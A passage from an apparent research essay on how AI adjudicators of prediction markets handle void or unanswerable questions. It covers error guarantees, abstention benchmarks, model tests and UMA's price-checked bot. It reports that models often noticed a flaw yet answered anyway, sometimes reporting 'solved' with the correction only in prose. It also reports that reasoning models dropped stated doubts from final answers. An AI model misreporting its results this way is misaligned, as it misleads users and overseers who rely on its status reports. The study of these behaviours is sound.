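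4. Lower the threshold in steps for as long as the bound stays within α, and keep the last threshold that passes.

The third step accounts for the possibility that a judge's low error rate on the sample was luck. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would still get 59 verdicts in a row right about 4.8% of the time. So to be 95% sure that the error rate is no higher than 5%, an operator needs to check at least 59 accepted verdicts and find no errors, or check more if there are any.

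The method also needs a good measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that language models overestimated how often people would agree with them, in both the probabilities they computed and the confidence they stated. The researchers therefore prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measured its confidence by how much these simulated people agreed. If confidence was too low, the system sent the question to a stronger and more expensive model, and if the strongest model was not confident enough either, the system abstained.

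They tested the system on people's comparisons of summaries and of chatbot replies. In each of 1,000 runs, they randomly split the data into one part for setting thresholds and another for testing. They set δ at 10%, so the system should meet its target in at least 90% of the runs.

| Data and target | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
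| | GPT-4, threshold fitted without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Jung and colleagues' full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% agreement | GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | GPT-4, threshold fitted without a safety margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Jung and colleagues' full method | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking a model's confidence at face value means applying Chow's rule as if the model's probabilities were accurate. On the chatbot replies, this met the target in one run out of a thousand. The models are now old, and stronger ones may be better calibrated, but an operator can't assume this without checking.

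Later work gives up less coverage to obtain the guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare each pair of replies in both orders, because judges tend to favour a position, and averages the two results. A verdict that changes when the replies swap places therefore counts as uncertain. To set the threshold for a target error rate of 10%, the method adds 0.1 for each correct verdict in the calibration data, subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one, and requires a total of at least 1. Error rates in the main tests were between 9.7% and 9.9%, so the method lost little coverage by being too cautious. But this guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the error rate could exceed the target with a particular operator's set, a risk that Jung and colleagues' method limits.

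A judge can also look for more evidence before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models judge whether answers to factual questions were true. If a judge was unsure, it received the top three web search results and ruled again. If it was still unsure, it abstained and marked the question for human review. Under a 20% error limit, search raised one small model's coverage on a set of real users' questions from 7% to 82%. Its coverage with search fell to 24% under a 15% limit and to 2% under a 10% limit. The search results made the judge less sure on 14% to 29% of questions.

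The formal proof in that work covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the best. They also reported a stricter version that corrects for this selection. The error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration they tested. It did so again when they repeated two of the web searches three months later, even though fewer than half of the web pages were the same.

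Some withholding is unavoidable under any method. If a system would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, it has to withhold at least 16 answers to keep errors to 5% of those it gives, even if it withholds only wrong answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower bound on abstention that holds for any distribution of data.

All these guarantees require new questions to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A threshold based on sports results may fail on questions about company headquarters. Even when the mix of questions stays the same, an overall error rate of 5% could include rates of 1% on sports and 30% on politics. Methods such as the one in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aim to control the error rate within groups of questions, but each group then needs enough checked examples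 of its own.

### The assumption that there is a right answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener's theory assumes that an unknown but perfect rule assigns the correct label to every case. Chow's probabilities can allow for cases that look identical but have different labels, but each case has one correct label. The studies of AI judges also assume this in their data. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues removed every pair of replies that people had called a tie, so each remaining pair had a winner. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, every answer is either true or false.

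A void question is one for which neither Yes nor No is correct. The conformal procedure can rule out both answers and leave an empty set, but that doesn't show the question is void. Under the theory, every question has a true answer, so every empty set counts as an error. For example, asking whether a head office is in Austin might produce an empty set if the office is on a ship, but if the ship is moored in Austin, the answer may be Yes.

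El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy for never making an error closely resembles the all-readings test for vague words. It keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all those rules give the same answer. Their theory assumes that one of the rules is correct and that more data would show which, but when readings of "moved the head office" give different answers, there may be no correct reading.

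Jung and colleagues' results hint at the same problem. On average, 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons where the system abstained, compared with 90.2% where it gave a verdict. So the system tended to abstain on comparisons that people also found debatable. In some of these, neither reply may have been better, but the method cannot distinguish such cases from close calls because it treats the majority's choice as correct. On another dataset, where people could declare a tie, GPT-4 agreed with them only 63.2% of the time when it had to judge every comparison. Jung and colleagues suggest that the tie option may explain the low agreement.

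Void questions can also undermine an error guarantee. Suppose an operator sets the threshold using only valid questions, and the system errs on 5% of the valid questions it answers. The system then receives 1,000 questions, 50 of them void, and answers 80% of each kind. It answers 760 valid questions, getting 38 wrong, and 40 void questions, getting all of them wrong. Its error rate is 78 out of 800, or nearly 10%.

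The operator could restore the guarantee by adding void questions to the calibration data and counting any Yes or No on them as an error. But a confidence threshold can filter out void questions only if the system is less confident about them than about valid ones, and there is little reason to expect that. A system with no information about Austin, Minnesota, may assign 97% confidence to Yes when the office moves there. If the head office is still in Chicago, the system may assign the same confidence to No, without detecting that there is no new chief executive. And it may assign only 50% confidence to Yes on a valid question because newspapers disagree.

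### Two kinds of doubt inside a model

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether confidence can pick out unanswerable questions. For five language models, it compared questions the model answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly, and questions that had no answer. It measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score for unanswerability than a randomly chosen answerable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

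Detectors of unanswerable questions scored between 0.54 and 0.67 when trained on the models' output confidence, and larger models did no better. Detectors trained on the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, scored between 0.97 and 0.99. But the direction in the hidden states that marked a question as unanswerable barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Whether a question has an answer therefore seems to be separate information from whether the model has the right answer, and output confidence is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer.

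The models did not use that information well by themselves. When prompted to check a question's premises, a model contested sound premises as well as false ones. Using the hidden-state detector to decide when to apply the prompt tripled the precision of the model's challenges. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable but answered it anyway.

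These results may not fully apply to prediction markets. The five models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the detectors require access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. More importantly, a question can become void after it is written. Nobody could have known from the Austin question that the firm would dissolve in April. A detector would have to judge the question together with its rules and the later facts.

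*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that existing abstention methods do not distinguish a defect in the question from a gap in the model's knowledge. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that a model's probability for its answer was a less reliable guide when questions were ambiguous, and that checking how often the model repeated an answer worked better. However, it counted an answer as correct if it was right on any reading of the question. That scoring is sensible for a search engine, but it would accept Yes for a move to Austin, Minnesota, and a market needs an answer that holds on every remaining reading.

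### Void as a third state

The remedy is to let a question be in one of three states: the right answer is Yes, the right answer is No, or the question is void. The adjudicator gives each state a probability. Escalating is an action the adjudicator can take, not a fourth state of the question, so it has a loss but no probability.

Suppose the costs are as follows.

- A wrong Yes or No on a valid question costs 1.
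- A Yes or No on a void question costs 0.6.
- Voiding a valid question costs 0.5.
- Escalating costs 0.2.
- A correct ruling costs nothing.

The numbers are invented, but the costs of 1 and 0.5 match the dollars per share at stake under a split payout. The 0.2 could be a fee of 0.05 plus a 15% chance that the human reviewer makes an error costing 1.

Consider two versions of the Austin question. In the first, the board appointed an interim chief executive, who by most accounts moved the head office to Austin. If she counts as the new chief executive, the answer is almost certainly Yes. If she doesn't, there is no new chief executive, and we'll assume that this market's rules then make the question void. In the second version, no one disputes the new chief executive's appointment, but newspapers disagree about whether the office moved.

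| | Interim chief executive | Conflicting reports |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Yes | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Probability of No | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Probability of void | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost of ruling Yes | 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.29 | 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Expected cost of ruling No | 0.55 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.79 | 0.50 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.53 |
| Expected cost of voiding | 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 |
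| Cost of escalating | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The adjudicator should escalate both questions if it can. If it can't, ruling Yes on the interim chief executive has the lowest expected loss, even though there is a 40% chance that the question is void. For the question about the conflicting reports, the adjudicator minimizes expected loss by voiding it, despite a 95% chance that it is valid.

The top probabilities, 0.55 and 0.50, hardly differ, so a system's confidence alone would not distinguish these cases. A system with only the labels Yes and No would do worse. It would ignore the chance that the interim question is void and rescale the Yes and No probabilities to sum to 1, which makes Yes 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 92% likely. Under Chow's rule with d at 0.2, it would answer.

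The odd result arises because these penalties make a void ruling a way to hedge. Let n be the probability of the less likely answer and v the probability that the question is void. The expected penalty is n + 0.6v for ruling for the likelier answer and 0.5(1 − v) for voiding, so voiding has the lower expected penalty whenever n + 1.1v is more than 0.5. Doubt about what happened therefore counts almost as much towards a void ruling as doubt about the question. The sum n + 1.1v is 0.505 for the conflicting reports, nearly all of it from n, but only 0.49 for the interim chief executive.

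Both rulings minimise the expected cost, but only by margins of 0.01 and 0.005, so slightly different costs would reverse them. If voiding a valid question cost 0.6 instead of 0.5, the adjudicator would rule Yes on the conflicting reports. But raising that cost would only make void rulings rarer, and would not help the adjudicator find out whether an interim chief executive counts. A void ruling is also a claim that neither answer is correct, which the adjudicator itself believes to be false for the conflicting reports. By voiding that question, it would be avoiding a choice between two uncomfortable verdicts, as some Scottish jurors did with "not proven".

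### What each kind of evidence is worth

A void ruling should therefore need its own evidence, separate from the evidence about what happened. The example shows how much difference the right kind can make. Suppose the adjudicator can learn one thing for certain before it rules, and cannot escalate. It can learn either whether the question is valid or which answer would be right if it is. (Assume that the answer to one does not affect the probability of the other.)

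| Lowest expected cost | Interim chief executive | Conflicting reports |
|---|---|---|
| With no further evidence | 0.29 | 0.475 |
| After learning whether the question is valid | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| After learning which answer is right if it is valid | 0.24 | 0.03 |

For the interim chief executive, the adjudicator should study the rules and any earlier rulings on interim appointments. More detail about the move would hardly help, because the adjudicator already believes that the office moved. For the conflicting reports, it should find a staff list or telephone the company, and studying the rules further would be almost no help. The adjudicator can't tell from a single confidence score which of these to do. An automatic web search, like the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, suits the conflicting reports but may not help with the interim chief executive.

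The AI should escalate both questions to a human, but one needs somebody who knows the platform's rules and the other needs somebody who can establish facts. If the AI passes on only a low score, the reviewer has to start again. It should pass on the probability that the question is void, the suspected defect, and its probabilities for Yes and No if there is no defect.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* applies the idea to error guarantees by setting separate limits on how often a system may answer an unanswerable question and how often it may answer wrongly. The limits in its tests were 15% and 50%, which are far too loose for a market, but the tests show that an operator can control the two errors independently. The operator can therefore set a strict limit on wrong answers without pushing the system to call valid questions void.

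The final adjudicator, who cannot escalate, is the most likely to use a void ruling as a hedge. A burden of proof, such as a clause that resolves the market No unless reliable sources establish the move, would settle the case of the conflicting reports. It would not settle the case of the interim chief executive, because her move is not in serious doubt and the adjudicator must still decide whether the question referred to her.

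## How well do current AI models recognise unanswerable questions?

An adjudicator can't void a defective question, or tell a human reviewer what is wrong with it, unless it notices the defect. Researchers have tested language models on this for years, using datasets such as SQuAD 2.0, which mixes questions that a passage answers with questions that it doesn't, and CREPE, which collects false presuppositions from questions that real people asked. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 such datasets, with more than 35,000 prompts, into *AbstentionBench* and tested 20 models on it.

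### Six kinds of unanswerable question

AbstentionBench sorts its unanswerable questions into six types, which overlap. Only some of them would justify a void ruling.

| Type | An Austin version | What an adjudicator needs |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The board appointed no new chief executive | A rule for that case, or a void ruling |
| Underspecified intent | "Austin" could be in Texas or Minnesota | A rule that ranks the readings, or a void ruling |
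| Subjective | "Was the move a good idea?" | A named judge or measure, or a void ruling |
| Underspecified context | The case file leaves out the staff numbers | The staff numbers |
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows where the office is | A burden of proof |
| Stale | The office moved after the model's training ended | A web search |

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as abstaining if it avoided a direct answer in any way, for instance by admitting ignorance, adding a caveat or pointing out a flaw in the question. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

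Recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions whose answers nobody knows to nearly zero on one medical dataset. The models had the most trouble with subjective questions and questions with false premises or missing details. Average recall was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Surprisingly, training models to reason made them worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help. The researchers made problems in those subjects unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. The models frequently included doubts in their written reasoning but omitted them from the final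 answer.

The developers of Tülu 3, a family of models, released a copy after each stage of training, which helps to locate the cause. Abstention improved on most types of question in the early stages, then fell in the last, which rewards answers that a program can check. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also suggests that the reward is the problem. It reports that reasoning models abstain better on tasks that lack necessary information when they are rewarded for reasoning efficiently instead.

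### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

The models tested in AbstentionBench are now old. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models, including several of the strongest available in late September 2026. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent solvers checked every answer. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

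In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 millimetres. The flawed version adds that a gauge measured the left end moving down by 2.84 millimetres. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then solved the problem without the gauge reading and reported "solved". Sonnet 5, an older Anthropic model, took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5, a small model, based its calculation on the reading.

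GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving valid problems did not fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the flawed problems, though on a separate set of 25 valid problems it solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19.

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject a flawed problem 12 times in 90. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of the 12 came from the beam problems, where disregarding the gauge is a natural fix. An engineer who reads such a reply learns what happened, but a program that reads only the status would treat the problem as solved. In five of the 11 corrected answers, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part that a program would read.

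An AI adjudicator could make the same mistake if it found that there was no new chief executive, checked whether the old one had moved the office, and returned No. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes treating failures to abstain generally as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. In engineering, the user may want the substitute question answered, but traders have bet on the original one.

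*FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a mathematics problem with conflicting conditions usually has several answers rather than none, because each consistent subset of the conditions defines its own problem. Its method trains models to list all of these answers instead of rejecting the problem. This would help when a market's rules name both a company's filings and its website as the deciding source, and the two disagree but each gives a clear answer on its own. The list would show the adjudicator whether the conflict affects the outcome, as the all-readings test does for vague words, but choosing between the sources would still require a rule.

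### The options on the answer form

Yang and Wang later repeated the test on four Anthropic models with a new form. It replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to name the type of defect and give a reason, but it didn't tell them to look for defects. Each entry below gives the result with the original form, then with the new one.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both versions handled correctly |
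|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12, then 30 | 28, then 30 | 12, then 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9, then 30 | 24, then 19 | 8, then 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27, then 30 | 29, then 25 | 26, then 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0, then 15 | 11, then 7 | 0, then 7 |

Changing one field raised Opus 4.8's rejections from 9 to 30, an increase larger than the gap between it and its successor. Part of the increase may come from asking for a reason, which could prompt a model to check the problem as well as report on it. An operator who gives an AI adjudicator only Yes and No, or a vague "cannot answer", may therefore wrongly conclude that it can't recognise void questions, when it only lacks a suitable option for reporting them.

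Three of the four models also solved fewer valid problems with the new form. The scores are unstable. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but about a day later it rejected 12 with the same prompts and the same reported model name. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its behaviour varies that much without any change. Either explanation is a problem for a market, where two identical questions should get the same ruling.

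### Flaws that nobody planted

Yang and Wang deliberately put one definite flaw in each problem, but people who write market questions introduce flaws by accident. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of accidental flaws. Mathematicians wrote difficult problems for a benchmark, and the researchers kept 99 that reviewers had rejected because the problem contradicted itself, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model earned credit on these only if it diagnosed the flaw.

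The highest-scoring model, GLM-5, averaged 49.5% over three attempts, while GPT-5 scored 43.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6%. Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%, although it solved 56% of the valid problems in the benchmark's easier set. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three attempts on 74% of the problems, so on many of them it could find the flaw but didn't do so reliably. Newer models are far better at mathematics and would probably score higher.

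Models also recognise some kinds of flaw better than others. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tested models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, created in six ways. Several models did fairly well when a number was missing, but altered qualifiers and weakened conditions remained difficult, and no model did well on all six. If the same holds for markets, an AI should notice a missing deadline more easily than a missing definition of "moved".

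Models also struggle with ambiguous questions in conversation. One task at SemEval-2026, a workshop where teams compete on the same language problems, required systems to answer questions using a conversation and a set of documents. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) found that underspecified questions were the hardest category for every model tested. Large models scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on answerable questions, but all but the best models scored below 0.374 on underspecified ones. The task's organisers had observed that models tend to pick one plausible interpretation, even when instructed to ask for more information.

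### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to the way developers train and grade models. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, and a model that has seen such a fact only once can't reliably tell the true version from a false one. They prove that the model's rate of false statements at this stage is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

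Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions. Two models know the answers to the same 80 and have no idea about the other 20. One model guesses and gets 10 of the 20 right, while the other answers "I don't know".

| Grading | Model that guesses | Model that says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 otherwise | 90 | 80 |
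| 1 point if right, minus 3 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" | 80 + 10 − 30 = 60 | 80 |

When a benchmark gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a model that guesses ranks higher than an equally capable one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few specialised tests of honesty won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

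They propose writing the penalty into the instructions of existing tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the second row. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 70% the expected score is −0.2, so it should not answer. This is Chow's rule with d set to 1 − t. When the penalty is stated, the model does not have to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be.

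The remedy depends on models knowing how likely they are to be right, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models do. It also does little for void questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error does not fit ambiguous questions, such as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. "I don't know" also scores 0 whether the model lacks a fact or the question lacks an answer, so a model that correctly explains that there is no new chief executive gets the same score as one that hasn't looked. A test for adjudicators could fix this by accepting "void" as an answer, with a point if it is right and the full penalty if it is wrong.

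Incentives cannot be the whole explanation either. They fit the decline in Tülu 3's last stage of training, which rewarded only checkable answers. But when Yang and Wang changed only the answer options, leaving training and scoring the same, rejections more than doubled for three models. They note that their results are consistent with the argument about grading, although they did not design the experiment to test it.

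### The opposite failure

AbstentionBench includes answerable questions because a model that rejected everything would catch every unanswerable one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models did abstain, they were usually right to. Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision. In Yang and Wang's first test, models also rarely rejected valid problems, except for the open model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 of the 30.

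Warning models about flawed problems can also make them reject more valid ones. On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang told the models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data and let them mark a problem as "flawed". Every model that had missed a flaw rejected more of the flawed problems, but five models also rejected more valid ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high for a market, because void questions are much rarer there than in these tests. Unanswerable questions make up 44.7% of the 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts used in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, even the human expert's check found that only about 3% of forecasting questions were void. At that rate, if a model caught every void question but wrongly rejected one valid question in 30, about half of the questions it rejected would be valid.

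| Out of 1,000 questions | Void questions caught | Valid questions rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 447 are void, as in the benchmark | 447 | 18 | 96% |
| 10 are void | 10 | 33 | 23% |

The same model does very well in the first row, but in the second it would void three good questions for every bad one. A small test can't rule this out, because a model that wrongly flagged none of 30 valid problems could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. An operator should therefore test an AI on hundreds or thousands of ordinary valid questions before letting it void questions by itself, however well it does on a set of broken ones.

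### When the model is the judge

The tests so far assume that examiners know which questions have an answer. Developers also use language models to judge questions that careful people could answer either way, such as whether a comment is toxic. They usually choose a judge model by how often it agrees with human raters, who must each pick one label.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can select the wrong judge. Rating indeterminacy occurs when a single rater finds more than one label reasonable because the instructions are vague or context is missing. If the rater has to choose one label, the record doesn't show that others also seemed reasonable.

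Suppose raters consider two comments, and those who would accept either label choose each one half of the time.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Chose "toxic" when forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Second comment | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

The forced choices are identical for both comments, but a website that removes any comment that at least half of the raters would accept as toxic should delete the first and keep the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the last column from the forced choices alone unless the instructions say how to label a comment that fits both descriptions.

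When several labels are reasonable, a judge model forced to pick one may choose differently from people. If it leans towards "toxic" where people lean towards "not toxic", it will seem to disagree with them even when it finds exactly the same labels reasonable. Another judge may match people's forced choices while accepting a different set of labels as reasonable. In 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, the usual method of comparing forced choices picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked by asking for every reasonable label. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by forced choice on the toxicity task and Mistral Small came seventh, yet Mistral Small was the best at reproducing people's decisions about which comments to remove.

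These figures depend partly on simulation. The researchers had the models mark every reasonable label, but the existing human data contained only forced choices, so they tried a range of assumptions about how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The forced-choice method did worst when they assumed this was common, but the true rate is unknown.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "Maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable. The instruction is essential because raters would otherwise use "Maybe" for any kind of doubt, as some Scottish jurors did with "not proven". If an organisation already has a large set of forced-choice labels, asking people to give every label they consider reasonable for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit.

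Testing an AI adjudicator against past market rulings has the same problem. Two AIs might both rate Yes and No as defensible for the half-moved office, but the one that happens to break the tie as the voters did would score higher. If the past rulings include p3, they help only where voters used it consistently.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the published Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and express uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities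 and limits".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) covers the company's general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, use judgement in real decisions, and put the company's more specific guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, provided they don't conflict with the constitution.

Both companies are mainly describing an assistant that talks to the person who asked the question. If her request is ambiguous, the assistant can ask what she meant, and her reply settles the matter. If, in July, an adjudicator asked whoever wrote the Austin question which Austin she meant, it would be letting her choose who gets paid. An operator therefore has to add its own instructions for handling a false premise or a second reading, and include a status for reporting it.

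### Withholding for the right reason

Most of these tests record whether a model withheld an answer, but not why. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The model in that paper learned to reply "I don't know", and it also gives this reply to questions that are unanswerable as posed. The benchmark counts this as a success, but in a market, a human reviewer would be unable to tell whether a company had no chief executive or the model's web search had failed.

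Even benchmarks that sort unanswerable questions by type may miss why a model withholds an answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* observes that a question's label is the same for every model, whereas the reason a particular model can't answer may be specific to that model. Suppose a model is asked whether a new chief executive, who doesn't exist, has moved the office. It might withhold an answer only because it found no news about her. It would get full marks for recognising a false premise, but might then rule Yes after reading an unreliable report that she had moved the office.

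In Yang and Wang's results, for example, gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7. But gpt-oss-120b's only stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, and it gave the same reason for rejecting 14 valid problems. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections. AI raters made these assessments, and no human expert has checked them.

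Scoring reasons also requires an answer key that identifies the defect in each question. Yang and Wang could write one because a solver can prove that a beam's end must rise. Competent readers may disagree about whether the question about the half-moved office or the interim chief executive has a defect at all, and a test with only clear cases can't show how a model would handle that disagreement.

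## How do AI systems that settle prediction markets treat void questions?

Prediction market platforms record how every question ended, and several researchers have used these records to test AI systems as adjudicators. UMA has also run an AI system alongside its human proposers. Little of this work shows whether an AI can recognise a void question, because the designers usually either let the AI choose only between Yes and No or did not score void questions separately.

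### UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot

UMA started its Optimistic Truth Bot in March 2025. The bot follows Polymarket questions and chooses among Yes, No, 50-50 and Too Early. It posts its choice on the social network X and has no effect on payouts. As UMA described the design in July 2025, a question goes through these steps:

1. A human proposes an answer to the oracle. The bot waits for this because it suggests that evidence now exists.
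2. A router labels the question as price, sports or general.
3. A solver looks for the answer. For prices and sports, it writes a short program that fetches the figure from a data provider. For other questions, a different solver searches the web through the AI search service Perplexity, and a filter deletes every sentence that has no link to a source.
4. An overseer checks the answer's format and compares the answer with the market price. If the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome, the overseer marks the answer "UNSAFE".
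5. If the overseer rejects an answer, it sends the router a hint about the fault, such as a missing citation or the wrong time zone, and the router tries again.
6. After four failed cycles, the overseer labels the market "Too Early". The bot waits five minutes and starts again.

In the final step, the bot treats a failure to find evidence as a sign that the answer is not available yet, though four failures show only that it could not produce an answer that passed its own checks. UMA expects the loop to reach an answer once the data exists, which assumes that the data will eventually exist. Waiting will help if the event has not happened yet or a data provider is offline. But if a court has sealed the company's records, or the question asks about a chief executive whom nobody appointed, the bot could repeat the loop every five minutes for years.

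Too Early is arguably a good fallback. Judging by UMA's figures, most disputes seem to be about premature proposals, so the label will often be right. Also, if the bot were proposing for real, a mistaken Too Early would delay the traders' money, while a mistaken 50-50 that nobody disputed would irreversibly pay them the wrong amounts.

The "too early" label is still misleading because it implies that a reviewer should come back later, even though she may need to read the rules or look for a better source. A separate status such as "no answer found" would avoid this without changing the rest of the loop.

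### A verdict that depends on the price

The price check is meant to catch bad data. If a sports league's feed sends the wrong score, the bot's answer will clash with the odds and the overseer will reject it. The check makes sense for a baseball game that thousands of traders have watched, but less sense when the answer depends on a clause most of them haven't read.

In the Kalshi market on US oil reserves, for example, Yes was the right answer but cost only 12 cents before the official report came out. That price implies 88% confidence in No. If a bot with UMA's rule had read the report before the traders did, it would have marked the correct answer as unsafe. It could then have used up its four cycles and labelled the market Too Early only because traders disagreed with it.

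The check also misses wrong answers that agree with the market price. As UMA describes it, the check cannot test a void ruling, because a 50-50 resolution has no opposite outcome.

Near the end of a market, the price partly reflects what traders expect the oracle to rule. If the ruling also depends on the price, traders and the oracle can reinforce each other's mistakes. A trader with a large position could try to push the price past 85 cents so that the bot rejects the other answer. That would be expensive in a busy market but might be affordable in a quiet one. Nobody has a reason to try it while the bot only posts recommendations.

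Human adjudicators have used prices in a similar way. Polymarket Guide's *Developing an Oracle Philosophy*, an unsigned handbook for traders, describes UMA as habitually treating the price as a sign of how a market should resolve. The AI company Gensyn wants to rule this out. Its *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes that an oracle's first answer depend only on the truth and the state of the world, not on who has bet what. The Optimistic Truth Bot fails this condition because a change in the price alone can change its answer.

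### How accurate is the bot?

UMA published accuracy figures for the bot on 3 June 2025 and again on 30 June in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025).

| Date | Accuracy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | "upwards of 90%" | Not defined |
| 3 June | About 78% | All types of market, from more than 3,000 processed |
| 3 June | 95% | Yes and No only, ignoring 50-50 and Too Early |
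| 3 June | 99.3% | Sports and asset prices |
| 3 June | 72% | Whether or how often someone says a given word, ignoring Too Early |
| 30 June | About 95% | Excluding "early or ambiguous cases" |
| 30 June | About 78% | All types of market |
| 30 June | About 60% | An earlier prototype by an outside contributor |

The 78% and 95% figures are compatible. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution, which suggests that in many of the ignored cases the bot said Too Early when the market had an answer. If UMA sorted the cases by the bot's answer and both figures cover the same markets, the bot answered Yes or No in at most 78 ÷ 95, or about 82%, of cases, and about 5% of those answers were wrong. The share was about 82% if the bot was wrong in every ignored case, and smaller if some of the ignored answers were right.

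The 95% figure is the fairer one to compare with human proposers, because they can also skip questions. It would just meet the accuracy standard for UMA's list of approved proposers.

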